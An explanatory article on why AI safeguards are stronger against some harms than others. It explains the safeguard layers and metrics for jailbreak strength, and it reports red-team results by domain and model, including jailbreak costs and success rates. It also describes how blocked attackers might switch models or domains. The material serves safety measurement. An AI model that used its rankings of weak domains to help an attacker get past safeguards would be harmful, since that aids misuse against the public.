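# Uneven AI safeguards across types of harm, and where blocked attackers go next

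## What safeguards do and how their strength can differ

AI safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping people do harm. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They need safeguards because a model with broad enough knowledge to explain a blood test or repair a company's software also has knowledge that a poisoner or a hacker could use. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, put filters around the models and monitor how people use them.

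Safeguards work much better against some harms than others. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about five hours to break one model's defences against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its defences against other harms. With a gap that wide, people stopped by the stronger safeguard may be able to switch to a type of harm that is less well protected.

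### The basic terms

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a harmless example. A hypothetical public library runs a chatbot for its readers and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels or the answers to the weekly quiz.

A harm domain is a class of misuse that a developer defends and tests as a unit. For the library, endings are one domain and quiz answers another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Other testers divide domains differently, and safeguards are rarely equally strong throughout a domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models sometimes answer particular malicious requests without any trick, even in a domain that they otherwise guard.

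A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A reader who finds a phrasing that makes the chatbot name one murderer has found a jailbreak. If the same phrasing works with almost any title, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most of a harm domain. Testers define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate above 75%, meaning the model complies with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in 2025 of "the majority of questions within a domain". Davies explains that testers care about universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so a single bad answer is of little use to a serious attacker.

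Red-teaming is testing safeguards by attacking them with permission. The library might pay a crime-fiction fan to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to reveal endings and to report every phrasing that worked. Some requests will still be hard to judge after red-teaming. For example, a student might ask how a novel ends because she has an essay due on how the author plants clues. Her request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

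An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's answers. If the library gave away copies of its chatbot in this way, readers could retrain them to reveal every book's ending, and the library could not take the copies back.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

A request to a commercial chatbot passes through several layers of safeguards. Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach defence-in-depth.

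The first layer of safeguards is the user's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies that build on its models to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. How the later layers behave can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting of the Astra model for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, and a looser one, with advanced cybersecurity abilities, for a small group of approved testers.

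Next, an input filter checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. When it flags a request, the system may refuse, or it may give the model extra instructions that steer the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using such instructions when users seem to be producing spam or malware. The system may also send the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that the classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, as biology or chemistry, or as attempts to copy the model's abilities went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

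Dual-use requests make it hard to decide what the filter should block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Blocking all such work would hinder the development of similar drugs, but allowing all of it might help a poisoner. Anthropic launched with almost all biology blocked. In August 2026 it began allowing everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and in its own tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

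A request that clears the filter reaches the model, whose refusal training is the third layer. Human or AI raters teach the model not to respond to harmful queries. Developers also attack the model and train it on the attacks that worked, but they need an example of a failure before they can train against it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to monitor Google's models, calls training the first line of defence. Developers do build it first, although requests meet other layers before it. Some developers also monitor the model's written reasoning or internal activity while it works.

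An output filter then checks the reply and can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent. It can also act before the reply is complete. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, lists refusals that cut off a reply while it is still streaming to the user.

The last layer works after the conversation. Anthropic summarises exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns, such as an automated influence operation, that no single message would reveal. It can then warn a user or close the account. All this depends on stored records, and with Fable 5 the company began to keep all traffic for 30 days, which many firms in regulated industries found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records can be stored in the customer's own cloud and the warnings go to the customer's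 staff. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention, and therefore without the monitoring that depends on it.

The safeguard layers differ in whether a developer can build them for just one type of harm, and in what happens to them when the model's weights are public.

| Layer | Can it serve one harm domain only? | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
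| Account checks | Sign-up checks cover every domain; special permissions can open just one | Gone |
| Input filter | Yes | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds one |
| Refusal training | Partly: developers can put extra work into one domain | Stays in the model, but users can remove it |
| Output filter | Yes | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds one |
| Later monitoring and bans | Detection can; a ban shuts the account for every purpose | Gone |

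Refusal training is partly specific to each type of harm. OpenAI put extra effort into training Astra to refuse cyber requests, and the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Bans apply across all types of harm. Someone banned after a biology classifier exposes them can't use the account for fraud or hacking either, so a strong safeguard in one domain slightly protects the others.

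Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all safeguards, because accounts, filters and logs are on the developer's servers and not inside the model. The downloaded model keeps its refusals, but the UK AI Security Institute finds that basic techniques remove them cheaply, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though the model loses some useful knowledge. The institute, however, says it is unclear how targeted and effective the method can be in practice.

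Most of what outsiders know about these layers comes from the companies that run them, and it is much easier to learn that a filter exists than how well it works. *Beyond Training* notes, for example, that Anthropic has not published a full list of the categories it refuses.

### Three kinds of unevenness

Safeguards can differ between harm domains in one model, between models in one harm domain, and between ways of accessing the same model. The UK AI Security Institute groups its findings this way. To measure one of these differences, a tester has to hold the other two constant. Comparing one company's biology safeguards with another company's fraud safeguards, for example, doesn't show whether a difference comes from the model or the harm domain.

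Safeguards differ in strength across types of harm largely because filters cover only some of them. The new classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model. They did not cover fraud, which was left to refusal training and the company's more general monitoring. Davies attributes the gap in safeguards between biological misuse and other harms to this sort of dedicated investment in a subset of requests.

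Models can also differ widely in how well they guard against the same type of harm. The institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely circulated jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The developer's name is only a rough guide to how well a model is safeguarded, because a developer may reserve its most advanced safeguards for some of its models.

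The least visible differences in safeguards are between routes to the same model. Some are deliberate. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement. Permissions can also be narrower, as on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which points security teams to one verification programme and life scientists to another. Other differences depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic compares images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material, while Google's cloud platform runs its own classifier on images that customers send to Claude. Services that let customers retrain a model, or reach it without some of the filters, may open further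 weaknesses, and downloaded weights are the extreme case.

Looser safeguards for approved users are a weakness only if the wrong people can get that access, and some can. Anthropic reports misuse by attackers who had stolen business customers' login credentials. Such an attacker looks like the customer to most of the safeguard layers.

### What a refused attacker can do

Suppose a man who has lost his job wants to break into his former employer's computer network. He asks a well-defended chatbot for help, and a cyber classifier blocks the request. He now has four options.

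A blocked attacker can try again with new wording, a new account or a borrowed login, but each attempt takes time and leaves evidence. Anthropic doubts that any developer can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to be detected before anyone uses them at scale. The strength of a safeguard therefore depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone closes his account.

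A blocked attacker can switch to a rival company's chatbot, which may have a weaker cyber filter, and a ban from the first company does not automatically apply there. He can also run an open-weight model on his own machine, where he has no account that a company can ban. The new model may be less capable, which matters if the break-in is difficult.

He can change his aim. Instead of breaking into the network, he might use the same account to ask the first chatbot for a convincing fake invoice to send to the accounts department. He has then moved from a heavily guarded harm domain to a less guarded one. The harm may be smaller, though perhaps not for an employer who pays the invoice.

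A blocked attacker may also give up. Safeguards are meant to achieve this, but it is the hardest outcome to observe because an attack that never happens can't be counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, describes this outcome as unlikely. It predicts that a refused attacker will try several models until he finds a weak one, settles for something less severe, or draws enough attention for security staff to catch him. That is a reasonable guess, but the tests measured models and provide no evidence on how often real attackers persist.

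A developer has to decide which gaps between safeguards matter. A weak fraud safeguard alongside a stronger biological one does extra damage if people blocked by the stronger one turn to fraud, and it may deserve attention anyway if fraud does enough harm by itself. Security economists call a system "weakest-link" when the whole is only as secure as its least protected part, and AI misuse fits that description only as far as attackers can and do move between types of harm. The developer also has to decide whether to spend the next hour of red-teaming on the domain where a break would be worst, even if the last one took experts most of a day to find, or on a domain where a break takes ten minutes to find.

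## How to measure safeguard strength in each harm domain

Davies's comparison of five hours with ten minutes measures safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Testers also measure how often attacks succeed, the dollar cost of finding one that works, and how much computing power the search uses. These measures can give different results. Both sets of defences in Davies's example eventually broke, so counting only successes would rate them as equally weak.

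### Four yardsticks

Attack success rate is the most common measure and the easiest to misread. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A tester who allows ten tries records a success rate of 100% for both.

Even for a single model, the measured attack success rate depends on how many tries the tester makes per request. If each try has a 5% chance of working, a tester who makes one try per request will report about 5%. A tester who makes 50 tries and counts the request as a success if any of them works will report about 92%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year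 survival on another. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately, and that many published comparisons fail one condition or the other.

Measured safeguard strength also depends on the form of the test. The technology company Cisco attacked 15 models, first with single messages and then over several turns of conversation. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, while three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. A buyer could therefore rank the models differently depending on which test they read.

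Expert hours measure the effort that a success rate leaves out. Davies reports that his team broke every leading model it tested, but that newer safeguards made the work much harder. Only a measure of effort can show that improvement. However, the hours depend on who the experts are, what tools they have and what they learned from the last model. They also depend on luck, since a second team might find the same weakness in half the time. Skilled people are too scarce to repeat the exercise often in every domain.

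Automated searches are easier to repeat, and testers can express their cost in dollars or in computing power.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often a given set of attacks works | The effort behind each success |
| Expert hours | How long skilled people need to find a way in | The experts' skill and luck |
| Dollars | What an automated search costs to run | The labour of building the tools, and the risk of a ban |
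| Computing power | How much calculation an attack uses | Human time and skill |

### Why an average over domains misleads

Any of these measures can mislead if a tester averages it across harm domains. The table gives attack success rates for two invented models, each tested with the same number of requests in every domain.

| Harm domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1% | 18% |
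| Chemical | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear | 1% | 17% |
| Cyber | 4% | 22% |
| Fraud | 82% | 23% |
| **Average** | **18%** | **20%** |

Model A has the better average but almost no defence against fraud, so someone who wants to cheat pensioners would choose A over B. Someone who wants to make a pathogen would choose B. The average also depends on the mix of requests. If the tester doubled the number of biology requests, A's average would improve even though the model had not changed.

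The remedy is to report each domain separately. MLCommons, an industry group that builds shared benchmarks, does this in a draft jailbreak test. Its paper, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), defines a "Resilience Gap" for each type of hazard as the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. The gap isolates the effect of the attack, but it should be reported with the starting figure, because a model that falls from 60% safe to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 80%, yet is still more dangerous.

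### FAR.AI's test, step by step

The FAR.AI leaderboard is the most complete public attempt to measure safeguard strength across several domains. Timm and colleagues began with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half are technical requests whose content is harmful even if the user gives no reason for asking. An AI model drafted these requests, and two specialists reviewed each one. The other half include an explicit harmful purpose, and specialists did not review them.

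The specialists disagreed more about the chemical and explosive requests, because those subjects overlap more with ordinary industry and teaching. Safeguarding may therefore be harder in those domains than in biology, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the safeguard. To check for this, the team had each model classify the requests as harmful or not, and the models classified all but one request as harmful.

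Next the team assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 common components. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 of them, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The team did not tailor the attacks to any model or domain.

Running every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team instead used a funnel with three stages, and judged each attack separately for each model and domain:

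1. The attack faces 8 goals in the domain and must succeed on at least 4.
2. It then faces 24 new goals and must succeed on at least 12.
3. Finally it faces all 72 goals and must succeed on at least 54, the 75% that a universal jailbreak requires.

The screening stage needs only 60,000 attempts per model. An automated grader scores every response for how fully it complies, whether it addresses the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response must pass all three checks to count as a success.

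### Turning the results into dollars

FAR.AI publishes two dollar figures that are easy to confuse. One is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives this figure as $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and may have to pay for many failed attempts before finding it. The other figure is the estimated cost of finding that first jailbreak, which is $206 for the same model and domain.

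The estimate assumes an attacker who takes candidate attacks one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. If it survives, he continues to 103 requests, enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. He stops at the first attack that passes. In simplified form:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

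Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten passes the first screen. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every candidate and another 95 on those that pass, an average of 17.5 per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker can expect to make 1,750 attempts and spend $35 to find one. The formula's redundancy term raises this cost when successes are near-copies of each other, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate weaknesses. A redundancy of 2 would double the expected cost to $70.

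The price per attempt depends on what the company charges for its model. If the company halved its prices, the cost to break would also halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The formula also omits account closures, although later monitoring should notice thousands of harmful requests from one customer.

The dollar amounts change a lot with the assumptions. If the attacker skips the first screen, the median cost across the five domains for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $393 to about $3,300. The models ranked in the same order at every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

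### When nothing breaks

Testers never broke two of the four current models in this test, so they could not calculate the price of a successful attack on either. They can still set a lower bound on that price by estimating how common working attacks could be, given that they found none.

Let p be the share of attacks in the pool that would work. If a tester draws n attacks independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

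(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, probably at most about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should therefore expect to test at least 333 attacks to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a minimum cost, which is $14,200 in FAR.AI's version of the calculation. The real cost could be far higher, or the pool may contain no working attack.

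The bound depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. Twice as many failed attacks would double it. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, so the matching figures don't show that the safeguards are equally strong.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the pool. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be right, because whoever found the jailbreak did not have to use FAR.AI's components.

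### How grading errors distort the comparison

All these figures depend on a grader that decides whether each response was harmful. To check theirs, Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand and reviewed every disagreement. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, with the highest rate, 7.6%, in chemistry. But it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, and that share varied widely by domain.

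The grader's misses matter because of the 75% threshold for counting an attack as universal. If an attack worked on every biology request, the grader would miss a third of the successes, so the attack would score about 67% and not count as universal. The table applies the same reasoning to all five domains. Its last column assumes that misses fall at random among the 72 requests of the final stage.

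| Harm domain | True jailbreaks missed | Expected score of a perfect attack | Chance that it reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 67% | about 8% |
| Explosive | 26.9% | 73% | about 41% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 77% | about 72% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 81% | about 92% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 89% | over 99% |

By this calculation, the grader would usually fail to count a flawless biology attack but would almost always count a flawless cyber attack, so biology safeguards could look stronger than they are.

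Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain all of the apparent extra protection in biology. Expert-built attacks passed the biology threshold ten times against Grok 4.3, an older model, so the misses are probably concentrated in certain attacks. The biology miss rate is also based on only 60 true jailbreaks, and the real rate could plausibly be from 23% to 46%. The companies' systems blocked most of the plain biology requests before the model could answer, which suggests that the extra protection is real, though the test leaves its size uncertain.

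Timm and colleagues say that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models, since the grader missed similar shares of true jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). That is reasonable for those two, but the miss rate for the stronger companies' models is unknown because their hand-labelled sample contained no true jailbreaks. The argument also does not apply to the comparison between domains, where the error rates plainly differ.

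A tester can correct for the errors:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With FAR.AI's error rates, a measured success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 75% in biology but only 56% in cyber. Holding both domains to the same true rate of 75% would require measured thresholds of about 50% for biology and 66% for cyber.

Other graders do worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Gao advises testers to publish their grader's error rates and to correct success rates for false alarms. FAR.AI's results would also need to be corrected for harmful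 responses the grader missed.

Extra graders can correct errors only in the responses they review. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Anthropic's models over ten categories of harm, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The panel re-examined only apparent successes, so it could remove false alarms but not recover jailbreaks that the initial check had missed. A tester also can't safely borrow error rates from another study, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a grader's reliability changes with the attack and the model. It also notes that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. A tester who compares domains therefore needs human labels from each one.

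### What a cost to break leaves out

FAR.AI used static attacks, which its team wrote in advance and did not adjust to the model's replies. A determined attacker would adjust. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which researchers tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' designers had reported failure rates near zero. FAR.AI left out tailored attacks because they cost too much to run at scale. Its prices are therefore less informative for strong safeguards than for weak ones, which fail even against static attacks.

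A model can also comply with a harmful request and give a wrong answer. Red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, labelled FAR.AI's responses. They judged whether each answer was specific enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked the answers. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers should not rely on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

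The effort an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to the effort a novice would need. The experienced red-teamer's attacks produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random ones, from half as many attempts. Even the random search used a toolkit that specialists had built. A novice without it might never find a jailbreak, or might copy one from a forum in a few minutes.

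Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks separates some of these questions. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. Success rates mainly measure the range of tasks, and the cost to break mainly measures how hard the jailbreak is to obtain, but neither measures how much the answers would help an attacker.

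### Measuring effort in computing power

Computing power avoids one fault of the dollar figure, its dependence on what companies charge. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor, which security engineers use for the effort needed to break a system. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. When a model processes text, the number of steps is roughly:

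operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The tester adds up the operations over successive tries and plots the total against the share of requests that have gotten past the safeguard so far. This "risk-compute curve" shows how quickly the safeguard fails and how much computation it takes to get half of the requests through.

The curve can show differences that a success rate hides. Using one kind of low-compute attack with ten tries per request, the researchers broke 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% of requests to a version about 15 times larger. But breaking half of the requests took nearly three times as much computation on the larger model, 22.8 trillion operations compared with 8.2 trillion. The larger model was harder to break by this measure, but larger models also use more operations to write any answer,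 so some of the increase reflects size rather than resistance.

Curves can also cross. Under another kind of attack, a model with extra safety training was easier to break than the original at low budgets and harder to break at high ones. Testing at a single budget would have shown only one of these results.

In that safety-trained model, the cost of breaking the safeguards on half of the requests varied about fivefold between categories of harm, from cybercrime (the cheapest) to harassment (the most expensive). Unlike FAR.AI's prices, these figures come from a model without a company's added filters, so they show that training alone can leave safeguards uneven.

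However, the absolute amounts of compute are tiny. A modern graphics chip can do twenty trillion operations in about a second, so a fivefold difference at this scale will deter nobody. The study covered ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters leading commercial models have and can't do the calculation for them, so dollars are the more practical unit.

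### Comparable reporting

A better measure of safeguard strength is of limited use if each developer picks its own. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes seven recommendations for reporting on biology safeguards.

Two changes would make companies' results comparable. First, developers should use shared benchmarks, break the scores down by type of biological risk, and publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Without that last figure, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Second, developers should report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.

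GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way a developer offers a model. It says developers should explain how their requirements will tighten as models become more useful for biological work, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Finally, to support legitimate science, it recommends giving vetted researchers access to more capable models, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the restrictions.

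Parts of this already exist. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one developer's results by category. Beam refused 62.9% of requests related to catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about research that someone could exploit, ranking second in both categories among the models compared. These scores show which requests a model refuses, but a tester would still need to measure how much effort an attacker needs to change the model's response.

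GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect account checks and later monitoring. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers and judge them against different kinds of attacker, but its analysis covers only biology. A developer who wants to know whether fraud safeguards lag behind biology safeguards would have to collect the same figures for fraud, using a grader that has been checked on fraud responses.

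## What tests have found: gaps between domains, models and forms of access

The most direct evidence of uneven safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report, which compares how long the institute's specialists took to find universal jailbreaks in different settings. The specialists counted a jailbreak only if it produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

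| What differs | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm domain, in one model | Other misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
| Provider, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Access | Open weights: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours | 15 |

The institute's chart labels all three comparisons "+10x across providers", but the label fits only the gap between providers. Davies gives the longer time for that gap, and ten minutes to five hours is a 30-fold difference.

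These pairs are examples of how far safeguards can differ, not averages. The institute does not name the models, and Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". "Other misuse" covers everything outside biology, so the ten-minute result doesn't show whether, for example, fraud safeguards are weaker than cyber safeguards.

Biology safeguards have also become much harder to break over time. The institute's red-teamers broke one model's safeguards in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. For a model released six months later, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked almost equally well, on 98% and 89% of biology requests respectively.

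The older model was therefore about as easy to break in biology as the model in the table was in other domains. If these models are typical, the gap between domains is recent, and it appeared because companies strengthened their biology safeguards but changed most others little.

### Four commercial models in five domains

FAR.AI's July 2026 test gives a finer breakdown by domain. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random attacks, of which 63 were universal jailbreaks against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per jailbreak found was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The 500 attacks built by an experienced red-teamer succeeded far more often, with 385 (77%) universal against Grok in at least one domain and 231 (46%) against Gemini.

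The table shows FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak by random search. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could give only a lower bound of about $14,200 for those models.

| Harm domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
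| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the red-teamer found none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of true biology jailbreaks, so a few may have gone unnoticed. Even so, an attacker who could break Grok's chemical safeguards for about $100 would probably have to spend over a hundred times as much on its biology safeguards, and might still find no jailbreak.

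Differences among the other four domains are much smaller, and their order depends on the measure. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by money spent per jailbreak found ($24), but the strongest of the four by the estimated cost of finding the first one ($206). The most likely reason is that many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks are variations on one idea, which count for less in the second measure. These figures are not a sound basis for a developer to choose between chemical and cyber red-teaming.

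FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

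The team also sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each company's systems blocked them before the model could answer. The figures below are average block rates across technical requests and requests with an openly harmful purpose.

| Requests about | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
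| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosive | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain that all four companies filter heavily. Google blocked almost every biology request and almost nothing else, which matches the pattern of its model's weaknesses. But filtering of plain requests doesn't explain every result. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok. OpenAI blocked very few chemical, nuclear or explosive requests at this stage, but GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the attacks in all three domains, so its refusal training or later filters must have stopped them.

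Requests that get past the filter can succeed without any attack. The team sent each request ten times, as a persistent user might. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, including seven of the 36 about radiological and nuclear material. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The domain pattern does not seem to depend on which random attacks the program drew. The ten combinations of domain and weak model fell in almost the same order of vulnerability under the random attacks as under the red-teamer's attacks (rank correlation 0.93). Both sets of attacks used the same components, though, so a different kind of attack could still reveal a different pattern.

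### Fraud, child safety and other harms

FAR.AI left out fraud, harassment and child safety. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers all three, but has no category for biological weapons. The study used 7,826 harmful requests to test three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved.

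All three models faced two kinds of attack. The attacking model either revised its approach after reading the replies or made a single attempt at persuasion. The table combines the results of both, using the study's own counts for six of the ten categories.

| Category of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
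| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Ethical and social harms | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Fraud and other crime | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| **All ten categories** | **5.8%** | **2.7%** | **8.2%** |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on fraud and other crime. Fable 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but its safeguards were the most uneven in relative terms, with attacks succeeding about 19 times as often on child safety as on cybersecurity. That ratio is imprecise because only four cybersecurity attacks succeeded. The study's text states that Fable 5 had the best result in nine of the ten categories, but its counts show eight, since Opus 4.8 did slightly better on information and politics.

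The gaps are larger between narrower categories of harm. Attempts to get Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time. The worst subcategory for Opus 4.8 was phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and for Fable 5 it was misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5's overall rate was 2.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss its weakness on misinformation.

Fable 5's advantage comes partly from replying less often. It replied to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the adaptive attack succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). The rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

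An attacker who gets no answer from Fable 5 gets no help, so the overall rate, which includes unanswered requests, is the right one for judging the safeguards as a whole. But the study used only harmful requests, so it can't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would also have left unanswered.

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models produce when their safeguards fail. It collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs across 15 categories from 23 models, without using jailbreak prompts, and scored each model's outputs from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Every model produced some harmful content in every category. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams but 0.47 for dehumanising content. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations.

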